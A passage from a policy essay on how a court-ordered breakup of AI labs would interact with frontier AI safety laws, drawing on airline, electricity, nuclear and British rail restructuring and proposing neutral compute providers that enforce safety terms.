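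New York's RAISE Act has the same thresholds and nearly the same duties, but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois passed the strictest of the three state laws in July 2026 and was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying payment to the audit's result.

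| Law | Whom it covers | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models; stricter duties above 10^25 operations | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
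| New York RAISE Act | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Disclosure duties in January 2027, frameworks and audits in January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because developers sell the same models everywhere. A federal law could still override them, and Pozza and colleagues note that the Trump administration would prefer one federal law to a patchwork.

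The state laws mostly let each company set its own minimum safety standards. A lab must describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and when it applies safeguards, but the laws don't specify which results should stop a release. If a rival's progress makes the framework inconvenient, the lab can rewrite it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. All three laws would have allowed Anthropic to loosen its pause pledge as it did in February 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that most existing rules rely on documents the developers write themselves, and that Illinois adds outside verification. But the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a lab with weak commitments could pass the audit if it kept them.

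Outside the EU, the fines are small too. A lab with annual sales of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Suppose it could earn $20 million by skipping a week of tests that its framework promised, and regulators would catch it half the time. The fine would have to exceed $40 million to outweigh the expected gain. A developer might face several violations at once, and the damage to its reputation could cost it more than the fine. The EU's maximum fine for the same lab would be $600 million, enough to outweigh the gain even if the Commission caught only one such case in 20. The EU law is therefore the only one of the four whose fines could plausibly still deter violations under stronger competition.

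### A lab spun off from its parent

A breakup could put a lab below the $500 million revenue threshold. Google's revenue is hundreds of billions of dollars, so its lab easily qualifies as large. If a court separated DeepMind from Google in July 2027 and DeepMind earned only $300 million of its own in 2028, its revenue that year would be below the threshold.

All three states define an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. If Google no longer controlled DeepMind, Google's revenue would stop counting by January 2029 at the latest. Only DeepMind's $300 million would then count, and the lab would lose its "large" status. This could happen sooner, because the laws don't specify whether a developer's affiliates are its current ones or those it had in the year whose revenue counts.

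The state laws would then not require DeepMind to publish a framework, summarise its risk assessments or hire an auditor. DeepMind would still have to publish basic reports and report critical incidents. But the main penalty clauses in California and Illinois cover only large developers, so a smaller lab that hid an incident would face no fine under them.

DeepMind is unlikely to fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. A lab can pass it with about 2.1 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and a contract to supply Gemini to Google Search would probably be worth more than $500 million a year. If OpenAI were split in two, both halves would also pass the threshold. The exemption for labs below it matters more for a new lab funded by investors, which could train a very powerful model before it sold anything.

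How the court separated the companies would also matter. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates might include major investors, but the legal test is control, and a small stake without votes, such as Google's in Anthropic, would hardly meet it. Google could also give its shareholders stock in DeepMind instead of selling the lab. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half of the votes at its parent company. If DeepMind's shares carried votes in the same proportions, the two men could control both companies, and Google's revenue might still count toward DeepMind's. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes this reading easier by defining a person to include a group "acting in concert", as Illinois does. Most breakup orders would try to prevent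 such shared control, and without it the companies would no longer be affiliates.

A company that kept only the products after a breakup would probably have no duties under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. If Google and DeepMind were separated, Google Search could put Gemini in front of billions of people, but only DeepMind would have to report on the model's risks.

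A court could close most of these gaps by requiring each successor to accept the duties of a large developer for a fixed number of years. New York and Illinois would at least learn about the change, because they require large developers to file a statement of who owns them and renew it when ownership changes. A privately held developer must also list anyone who has owned 5% or more in the past five years, which would usually include a former parent.

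### Thresholds on models and on companies

A government can also decide which developers to cover based on their spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, propose applying a law to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute. A spun-off DeepMind that spent $10 billion a year would remain covered even if it had no sales.

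Critics mainly object to thresholds based on a model's training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from spending more time on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count the compute used to create artificial training data or to restart a failed run, and labs could exploit those rules to keep a model just under the threshold. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are far from the frontier.

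A breakup can leave the resulting companies below a company threshold, a problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument about technology does not address. If the threshold were $1 billion a year and a court split a lab that spent $1.6 billion in half, each new company would spend $800 million and neither would be covered. A model's training compute doesn't change when its owner does, so thresholds on models cope better with corporate reorganisation, though they cope less well than company thresholds with changes in how labs build AI.

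The state laws apply their fuller duties only to developers above both thresholds, so a lab can avoid those duties by falling below either one. A law that covered developers above either threshold would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover some firms that pose little risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

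### American airlines after 1978

The United States opened its airline industry to more competitors while keeping minimum safety requirements. Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress then let airlines choose their own routes and prices, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Dozens of new airlines started, and fares fell. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its rules on aircraft, maintenance, and pilots' training and hours, and it could still ground an airline.

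Flying continued to get safer, and the large airlines had roughly half as many fatal accidents per flight in the decade after deregulation as in the decade before. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because safety had already been improving for years as jets replaced propeller aircraft and radar and pilot training got better. Accidents might have fallen faster under the old system. Still, the national figures did not show the increase in accidents that some critics had predicted.

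Comparisons between airlines are more worrying. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) found that among 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, less profitable ones tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, especially if they were small. All of them faced the same federal rules, so the legal minimum did not remove the effect of profitability on safety. Airlines could still differ in how well they met the minimum and how far they exceeded it.

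Later studies broadly agree that finances matter but disagree about how. Gregory Noronha and Vijay Singal (2004) used credit ratings and found that financially stronger airlines were safer. Peter Madsen, in *Perils and Profits* (2013), found that accidents and incidents were most likely when airlines were close to their profit targets, where a small saving on safety could decide whether they met them. If AI labs behave similarly, a spun-off lab might be most tempted to skimp on safety when it was almost profitable enough to satisfy its investors.

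The evidence on new airlines is mixed. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins (1989) found that airlines founded after deregulation had a much worse record of passenger deaths than established ones, while Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler (1989) found no significant difference. The best-known failure was ValuJet, a low-fare airline that started flying in 1993. One of its planes crashed in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board, after oxygen generators in the cargo hold caught fire. Investigators blamed its maintenance contractor, ValuJet's supervision of that contractor, and the FAA. Three months before the crash, some FAA staff had suggested that the agency consider making ValuJet requalify for its licence.

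Airlines had much stronger minimum safety requirements than AI labs have now. The FAA set binding rules, an independent board investigated every major crash, and passengers knew when an aircraft crashed. AI labs mostly write their own rules, and their failures can stay hidden for months. The White House Accord adds outside auditors, but the commitment is voluntary.

The airline case also shows that inspection staff needs to grow as new companies enter the market. The FAA cut its inspection staff in the early 1980s, just as new airlines were starting, and had to rebuild it later in the decade. Illinois's law partly addresses this problem by making large developers share the cost of administering it, so the state could hire more staff as labs multiplied. However, labs below the $500 million threshold pay nothing, and the state would know least about them.

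## Safety and reliability after electricity companies were split

The American electricity industry is a closer match for the vertical separation that reformers want in AI than airline deregulation, which brought in new competitors but did not divide any existing airline. From the late 1990s, many states ordered or pressed power companies to sell their power stations, and nearly half of the country's nuclear reactors moved to new owners. The other reactors stayed with regulated companies, so economists could compare the two groups.

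### What the states separated

For most of the twentieth century, a single company, called a utility, generated a region's electricity, carried it over high-voltage lines, delivered it through local wires and sent out the bills. State regulators set its prices to cover its costs and give it a return on its investments. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 promised competing generators access to the utilities' high-voltage lines, but the utilities often obstructed that access. *Divestiture Policy and Operating Efficiency in U.S. Electric Power Distribution* (Kwoka, Ozturk and Pollitt, 2008) reports that federal regulators made utilities run generation and transmission as separate units with separate prices in 1996, and that utilities still exploited their control of the lines, so in 1999 the regulators moved to put independent bodies in charge of running the grid.

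New Hampshire and Connecticut also ordered utilities to sell their power stations, while other states offered incentives to sell, such as approval of a merger. Between 1992 and 2000, utilities sold about 300 stations or transferred them to subsidiaries outside price regulation. These stations made up 22% of the country's generating capacity. By the end of 2003, about 20 states let at least some customers choose their electricity supplier.

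Critics worried most about the nuclear plants. A regulated utility could usually recover maintenance costs from its customers, but an independent owner would keep every dollar it saved by cutting staff or postponing repairs. The public would bear much of the cost of a serious accident.

### Reactors that ran for more of the year

Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, measured how well 103 reactors ran from 1970 to 2009, using each reactor's monthly output as a percentage of what it was designed to produce. Utilities sold or transferred 48 of these reactors between 1999 and 2007.

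They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose output at the sold reactors rose from 80% to 93% of capacity while output at the others rose from 85% to 88%. The sold reactors gained 13 points and the others 3, so the method attributes the 10-point difference to the sale.

The actual estimate was also about 10 percentage points. Most of the gain came from shorter outages, and a sold reactor ran for about two more weeks a year. Staffing fell, as critics had expected. At the six sold plants that Davis and Wolfram could follow in a 2011 draft of the paper, average employment dropped by 18% between the late 1990s and 2002, compared with about 6.5% at 24 plants that stayed with utilities.

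The main reason to doubt this result is that the sold reactors had been performing badly. Ten reactors shut down for more than a year between 1996 and 1998, when federal inspectors were finding many problems, and seven of the ten were later sold. They would probably have recovered somewhat under any owner. Leaving out the long shutdowns made the estimated gain smaller, but it remained large.

The gain also does not seem to come from buyers picking the reactors with the most room to improve. States made most of these decisions for all their reactors at once, and the result hardly changed when Davis and Wolfram dropped the exceptions, or even the whole Northeast, where many of the sales took place. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019), by the economist Daniel Karney, found the same kind of gain with more years of data. But the gain may depend on American conditions.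 *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) studied reactors worldwide and found that the effects of restructuring varied widely, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

### Whether the reactors became safer

A reactor that runs for more of the year could do so because its owner maintains it better or because its owner skips checks. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by making the same kind of comparison with safety records. She looked at four measures:

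- unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction
- fires
- the more serious enforcement actions by the federal regulator
- the radiation that workers received

All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. Hausman describes the estimates as noisy, because such events are rare, and concludes that safety was "if anything" better after the sales. Davis and Wolfram's draft similarly found that emergency shutdowns, known as scrams, fell by about 30% at sold reactors. This drop was not quite statistically significant, but the data ruled out a rise of more than about 5%.

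Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated Hausman's analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they saw as errors in its data and method. The improvement became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. Researchers appear to have found no sign that the sales made reactors less safe, and only disputed evidence that they made them safer.

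None of these studies can measure the risk of a catastrophe. If the chance of a meltdown were one in 10,000 per reactor per year and separation raised it tenfold, the 48 sold reactors would still have about a 62% chance of running for ten years without one. Hausman assumes, reasonably for a familiar machine, that small incidents are a guide to the risk of large ones.

### The income lost in a shutdown

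A typical plant with two reactors earns about $120,000 an hour, according to Picker's (2011) research summary, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*. Nearly all of it is profit, because fuel is cheap and the staff are on site whether or not the plant runs. When a utility's reactor broke down, the utility burned more coal or gas and regulators usually let it charge customers for the extra cost, but an independent owner loses the income the reactor would have earned.

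Suppose a $2 million repair would cut the chance of a 30-day shutdown by 5 percentage points. The shutdown would cost the owner about $86 million, so the repair saves $4.3 million on average and is worth making. If the price of electricity halved, the saving would fall to about $2.2 million, barely more than the cost. If the plant were due to close in ten days, the owner could lose at most $29 million, and the repair would no longer be worth making. Hausman gives a similar warning about plants that face closure, whose owners are in a position like that of a bank with little franchise value left.

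The same income can also make an owner reluctant to stop for an inspection. In late 2001 the federal regulator wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut by the end of the year so that workers could check the reactor lid for cracks. The owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the regulator let the plant run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The regulator's inspector general concluded that the regulator had allowed the delay largely to save the company money. The plant stayed shut for two years, so waiting was a bad risk for FirstEnergy as well as for the public.

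### Institutions that the sales left in place

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept its rules and its power to shut a plant, whoever owned it, and had to approve each licence transfer. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, dates the rapid growth of nuclear regulation to about 1970, so the new owners entered an industry that had been closely supervised for almost thirty years. Hausman thinks her result might not hold under a weaker regulator, because lost income encourages care only if an unsafe plant has to stop. The free-market think tank AIER (2026), however, argues that overcautious federal standards have made reactors needlessly expensive.

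Plant operators also inspect one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams that include engineers from other companies to examine each plant roughly every two years. It shares each plant's grade with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. The industry's own insurer considers these grades when it sets premiums.

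INPO can't close a plant, so it relies on embarrassing utilities and on the regulator's power to shut plants down. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. After the shutdown, it took its complaints to the utility's board, and the top executives left the following year.

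Operators have a financial reason to care about the safety of one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant's owner must buy private insurance, now about $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the other large reactors have to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors could therefore owe about $3.2 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The act also caps the industry's total liability at about $16 billion. Owners owe nothing beyond that cap, which weakens their reason to prevent the very worst accidents.

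### What happened to the wires

Separation also affected the networks. Utilities that sold their power stations became mainly distribution companies, which run the local wires. A utility that owns both power stations and lines can schedule repairs to them together, plan investment in both and share information quickly. Separate companies have to arrange this by contract or through the grid operator.

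Kwoka and colleagues examined 73 distribution businesses from 1994 to 2003, 28 of which sold most of their generating plant in that period, eight because the state made them. The researchers scored each business's efficiency every year by comparing its costs with those of the most economical businesses serving similar numbers of customers over similar lengths of line. The best possible score is 1, and the average for running costs was 0.69.

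| Change in efficiency score after the sale | Compared with businesses that kept their plants | Compared with the same businesses before the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Forced sales, running costs | −0.029 (may be chance) | −0.148 |
| Forced sales, running costs and new investment | −0.055 | −0.109 |
| Other sales, running costs | +0.001 (may be chance) | +0.023 (may be chance) |
| Other sales, running costs and new investment | +0.020 (may be chance) | −0.024 (may be chance) |

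Kwoka and colleagues emphasise a fall of about 20% (−0.148). But that estimate comes from only eight businesses, has no comparison group, and leaves out the first year after the sale. The comparison with businesses that kept their plants gives a much smaller fall. In both comparisons, forced sales appear to have done more harm than sales that companies chose or bargained over. This matters for AI because a court-ordered breakup would be forced.

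The fall in efficiency is also the opposite of what critics had feared, since a lower score means that a business spent more to do the same job. The scores don't separate wasteful spending from spending on careful upkeep. A company that stopped trimming trees near its lines would look more efficient until a line failed. The scores also don't measure power cuts, and the federal government's figures on the length of power cuts, collected from utilities across the country, start only with 2013.

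Triebs and Pollitt (2015), in *The Direct Costs and Benefits of US Electric Utility Divestitures*, are more positive about separation, which improved performance in most of their models and had a much larger effect than competition. An earlier version by Triebs, Pollitt and Kwoka covered transmission and power supply as well as local wires, so gains at one stage may have outweighed losses at another.

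### The blackouts of 2003 and 2021

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in Ontario and eight American states lost power. A joint American and Canadian inquiry traced the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse. The company's control-room alarm system had failed without the operators noticing, and three of its high-voltage lines had touched trees that it should have cut back. FirstEnergy still owned both power stations and lines, so separation is a poor explanation for its failure to cut back the trees.

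The inquiry also criticised the new independent body that oversaw the regional grid, because it lacked up-to-date information about some lines and had no agreed procedure with its neighbour for handling problems near their shared boundary. This weakness did come from dividing responsibility among more organisations. The inquiry did not judge restructuring as a whole and recommended a separate study of it.

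The lack of enforceable rules mattered more. FirstEnergy and others had broken several of the industry's reliability standards, but the standards were voluntary and nobody could fine a company for ignoring them. Congress made them mandatory in 2005, and from 2007 regulators could enforce them with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. This reduced one weakness, but blackouts continued. In September 2011, a failure that began in Arizona cut power to about 2.7 million customers there, in southern California and in Mexico.

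Texas had separated its electricity industry more completely than most states. In most of the state, different companies generate electricity, own the wires and sell power to households. In February 2021, severe cold shut down nearly half the generating capacity on the main Texas grid. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths.

During the 2021 freeze, Texas power companies had a strong financial incentive to keep their plants running. The wholesale price reached its legal limit of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, so a 500-megawatt plant that stayed on could earn $4.5 million an hour. Many plants failed anyway, mostly because equipment froze or gas ran short. Federal investigators had recommended better protection against cold after a similar freeze in 2011, but this was not binding and many owners did not follow it. Texas made such protection compulsory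 later in 2021. The risk of losing income seems to have led reactor owners to prevent everyday breakdowns, but it did not lead Texas owners to prepare well for a rare event.

Separation contributed to the Texas blackouts in two ways. No company had a duty to make sure the state had enough power in reserve, and wires companies cut electricity to some of the gas facilities that supplied power stations because the gas companies had not registered those facilities as essential. However, integrated utilities in neighbouring states also lost many plants to the cold. Their blackouts were shorter largely because they could import power, while the Texas grid has few connections to its neighbours.

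### British rail after privatisation

Britain split up its railways at about the same time. Until 1994 the state-owned British Rail ran both the trains and the track. The government then divided it into about 100 companies. Railtrack owned the track and signals, about 25 companies ran passenger trains, and contractors maintained the track.

Four fatal crashes followed within five years. A collision at Southall killed seven people in 1997, and one at Ladbroke Grove killed 31 in 1999. Derailments killed four people at Hatfield in 2000 and seven at Potters Bar in 2002. At Ladbroke Grove a train passed a signal at red, as other trains had done at the same signal eight times in the previous six years. The public inquiry criticised Railtrack for failing to deal with the signal and the train company for poor driver training.

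Hatfield was the accident that investigators could trace most clearly to the new structure. A cracked rail broke under an express train months after Railtrack and its maintenance contractor had learned that the rail was in poor condition. Replacement rails were already lying beside the track. Railtrack had kept few engineers who could check the contractor's work, and each company could expect the other to act. Railtrack collapsed financially in 2001, and its successor, Network Rail, brought maintenance back in-house.

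The accident statistics look better than this list suggests. Andrew Evans compared British rail accidents before and after privatisation in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007). Most kinds of accident became rarer at least as fast as before, and he estimated that about 150 people survived who would have died if the old trends had continued. As with the airlines, those trends are an uncertain guide to what would have happened without the change. British Rail had also had serious accidents before privatisation, including a 1988 collision near Clapham Junction that killed 35 people after faulty wiring left a signal showing the wrong colour.

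### What carries over to AI

The reactor sales resemble a spin-off of DeepMind more than a division of OpenAI into two labs. The same plants kept running under new owners, and the number of reactors hardly changed, but fewer companies ran them. Before the sales, the average reactor shared its operator with fewer than three others, and by 2009 with more than six. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether more competing operators would have been safe.

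Unlike an AI lab, a reactor owner also gains almost nothing from being ahead of its competitors. An extra week of running time earns a week of income but doesn't give the owner a lasting lead, so even a modest franchise value can make the owner careful.

An unsafe AI model can keep earning money, unlike a reactor that the NRC has shut down. The American government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5, but it has no permanent inspectors at AI labs and no routine procedure for deciding when a model must come off the market. Without these, a spun-off lab would lack the shutdown threat that Hausman thinks made reactor owners careful.

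The sales did not change the reactors, and most had been running for more than ten years, so engineers and inspectors already knew the main ways they could fail. AI developers replace their models within months, so a good safety record with one model is weaker evidence about the next. Texas may be a better guide, because plant owners there prepared badly for a danger they rarely saw.

The risk at the boundary between companies also applies to AI. Suppose Google and DeepMind were separate, and DeepMind discovered a dangerous flaw in the Gemini model behind Google Search. DeepMind would understand the flaw, but Google would be the company able to switch the feature off. The Hatfield rail crash and the 2003 blackout suggest that a breakup order should specify who must act on a safety problem, how quickly, and what information each company has to share.

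Labs could also adopt shared liability and a peer-review body like INPO. If six labs each had to pay up to $1 billion towards an accident at any of them, each would have a reason to care about its rivals' precautions and demand inspections. But peer review would be harder to arrange than in the nuclear industry, because a visitor from a rival lab might see an unreleased model, whereas an engineer who visits another company's reactor learns little that would help win customers. Labs would probably need independent inspectors and a regulator that could act on their findings.

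## A neutral compute provider that applies the same safety terms to every developer

Governments can shut down an unsafe nuclear reactor but have no routine way to shut down an unsafe AI model. The company that rents a lab its compute, however, can switch off the servers. If a breakup made the cloud businesses separate companies, one or more of them could become a neutral compute provider, which owns no frontier developer and serves every developer on the same terms. Those terms could include safety conditions.

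Compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas a supplier can withhold chips. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. AI Impacts' argument that a separate company at any stage of the supply chain could slow AI development relies on the same kind of leverage.

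*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares compute providers to banks, which must check their customers and report suspicious payments, and to airlines, which must identify passengers and sometimes refuse to let them board. It proposes that providers take on a similar role to support safety laws for developers, not replace them.

### From checking the customer to suspending service

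The checks would begin when a customer asked for enough chips to train a frontier model. The provider would identify the customer and its ultimate owners. Very few customers need that much compute, so the provider could investigate each one as thoroughly as a bank investigates a high-risk client and leave small customers alone.

The provider would then measure the training run. Providers already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. Suppose a lab rents 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy. After 30 days it has done about 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws. That is an upper limit for any one model, since the lab may have trained several smaller ones. Power use and traffic between the chips help distinguish one large run from several smaller ones. A frontier training run keeps a huge number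 of chips busy at a steady rate and exchanges little data with the internet.

The provider would also ask for evidence of safety testing. Heim and colleagues think a provider can't currently confirm that a lab ran a specific test without looking at the lab's code or data. It could instead require an auditor's certificate or proof that the lab had notified the government before supplying the chips. Some newer chips can run a program in a sealed area and produce verifiable evidence of what they ran, which might one day let a lab prove that it ran a test without revealing its model. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this for real AI workloads.

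Governments could require the provider to report every very large training run, or to report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The narrower rule would protect customers' privacy better, but it would leave more to the provider's judgment.

Suspension is technically the easiest step, because providers can already close an account. Heim and colleagues also suggest milder measures, such as slowing a customer's access or stopping one workload. These options matter because a lab can usually resume a paused training run from a saved copy, but switching off the servers that answer users would immediately disrupt every business that relies on them.

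### Why the provider should not own a lab

SpaceX owns xAI and rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic for about $290 million a week. If SpaceX had to enforce safety conditions, suspending Anthropic for a week could cost it that rent but would also hold back an xAI competitor, while suspending xAI would only hurt SpaceX. So Anthropic could never be sure that a suspension was about safety, and the public could never be sure that xAI was passing the same checks.

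The information a provider needs for these checks is also useful to a lab's competitors. Knowing how many chips the lab is using, and for how long, would help them guess the size of its next model and perhaps its release date.

Heim and colleagues warn that when a provider and a developer are the same company or close partners, they have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers, and possibly antitrust law to limit such partnerships. Their proposed rules would also cover a company's own use of its data centres, so Google could not avoid the rules by calling DeepMind's training runs internal.

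Minority stakes create a weaker form of the same conflict. Suspending Anthropic's access to compute would reduce the value of Amazon's stake in it, so Amazon would have to sell its shares to become fully neutral.

A neutral provider has no reason to favour one lab over another, but if it loses rent whenever it suspends a customer, it still has a reason to be lenient with all of them. Contracts that make labs pay whether or not they use the chips could reverse this incentive, because a provider that kept a suspended lab's rent and rented the same chips to someone else would have a reason to suspend labs too often. A contract could avoid both problems by sending the rent for suspended weeks to a third party.

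### Cheaper compute and safety

A separate compute company would also set the price that labs pay. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. More compute improves both, but higher performance makes a system harder to make safe. Three numbers determine the result:

- α (alpha), how strongly safety responds to compute spent on safety.
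- β (beta), how strongly performance responds to compute spent on performance.
- θ (theta), how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

Cheaper compute makes identical labs safer if θ is below α/β, and more dangerous if θ is above it. With α and β both at 0.5, the dividing line is 1. If a price cut leads every lab to buy four times as much compute and divide it in the same proportions as before, each lab's performance doubles. Its safety would also double if performance had no effect on safety. The table starts with a lab that has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster, which is odds of 4 to 1.

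| θ | Effect of better performance on safety | Odds of avoiding a disaster | Chance of avoiding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Divides it by 1.4 | 5.7 to 1 | 85% |
| 1 | Divides it by 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | Divides it by 4 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Nobody knows the real value of θ. Jensen and colleagues think a steep trade-off is probably more likely, but they also cite research showing that as models grew, their helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates. If the trade-off is steep, a monopoly provider that charged high prices would make labs safer, and competition between providers would make them less safe. If it is mild, the reverse is true.

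A provider that charged everyone the same price would also end the discount that an integrated company gives its own lab. In the model, a very large subsidy to one lab makes the race safer, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be more careful. A smaller subsidy often does harm. Google's cheap compute looks like a smaller subsidy, since it has not driven out DeepMind's rivals. Even a smaller subsidy can help, though, if the trade-off is moderately steep and the subsidised lab is the more productive one.

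Jensen and colleagues find that giving the most careful lab a discount on compute can backfire unless that lab is much more careful than its rivals, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. If the discount covers only compute for safety work, a lab can still use the same chips to make its model more powerful.

These results come from solving the model on a computer for many sets of values, and the analysis of prices mostly covers two labs. Labs in the model also can't enter or leave the race, so it leaves out the possibility that more expensive compute would bankrupt a newly separated lab.

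### Providers that compete by being lax

A provider with strict terms could lose customers to one with loose terms. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute, and its provider's testing requirements delay a release, which costs the lab $300 million. The provider would have to cut its price by 3% to keep the lab from switching to a competitor without those requirements. If the provider's profit margin were small, it might relax its terms instead.

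A lab that rents from several providers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, could avoid strict terms without moving all its business. It could send its riskiest training run to the provider that scrutinizes customers least, or split the run between providers to stay below a reporting threshold at each. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure both how fast a customer is using compute and the total used, and to report in a standard format so that someone can add up a customer's usage across providers.

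Providers could agree to impose the same terms, but American courts might treat a joint refusal to supply certain customers as an illegal boycott. A law that set minimum terms would avoid that problem and stop providers from competing for customers with laxer terms. Someone would still have to inspect the providers, and Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks and a register of advanced chips. They would let a provider keep its licence, or its access to new chips, only if it followed the rules.

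Nvidia's recent behaviour suggests that the threat of legal action can make a supplier stricter. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the company has indicated it won't sell to customers who rent more than half their graphics chips to Chinese companies. It did so while Congress was considering a law that could expose it to legal action. Nvidia also has much less to fear from competitors than most cloud companies.

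### Labs with their own data centres

A rule that barred cloud companies from owning AI labs would miss some labs that train in their own data centres. It would cover Google but probably not Meta, which has no cloud business, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, might avoid it by no longer renting compute to outsiders. In that case, a neutral provider would enforce safety conditions on OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the highest safety ratings, while Meta and xAI supervised themselves. Strict conditions would give labs that rent compute another reason to build their own data centres.

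One option is to apply the same legal duties to anyone who operates enough compute, as Heim and colleagues propose. But a company can't be relied on to cut off its own lab, so the government or an independent inspector would have to check compliance, and the advantage of a neutral provider would be lost. A more drastic option is to ban large technology companies from owning data centres, as AI Now suggests.

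### Training abroad and models that anyone can download

A lab that can't get compute in one country may find it in another. The Shanghai startup INF Tech reportedly gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, in a deal worth around $100 million. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's findings, adds that the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer.

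Heim and colleagues expect strict rules in one country to push risky projects towards countries with looser ones. They suggest an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. The United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that joined. This would work only while they kept their lead in chipmaking, and it could damage their own chip companies.

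Refusing compute is even less effective against models that have already been published. Anyone with suitable chips can run a downloaded model, and a provider that respects its customers' privacy can't see which model they are running. Mozilla estimates that downloadable models are about four months behind closed ones, so a provider that stopped a dangerous closed model might delay the availability of its abilities by only that long. The provider could do more by requiring tests before a lab trained a model it intended to publish.

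Sastry and colleagues also warn that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute halved every eight months, in line with the cost estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, below even the EU's threshold. Some specialised models are already dangerous at a much smaller scale and would never reach the threshold.

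### What a provider can't see

A provider can measure a workload without knowing its purpose. Training a model to find software weaknesses so that engineers can fix them would look much like training it to attack. A rule that applied only to large training runs would also not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents.

Even recognising a training run is difficult. Heim and colleagues cite software that identified ten kinds of AI workload with 95% accuracy, using data from a computing cluster at MIT. If a provider handled 10,000 workloads a year, including 20 frontier training runs, software that was right 95% of the time would find 19 of the 20 but wrongly flag about 500 others. Only about one warning in 27 would be real. Ignoring small workloads would remove most of the mistakes, but labs could disguise their work, and the usual signs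 of a training run change as methods improve.

Reading customers' code would answer more of these questions, but it would breach the confidentiality that cloud companies promise and put every lab's secrets in one place. A better option is for an auditor to examine the model under a confidentiality agreement. The provider would only need to know whether the auditor approved it.

### A duty to serve everyone and a power to refuse

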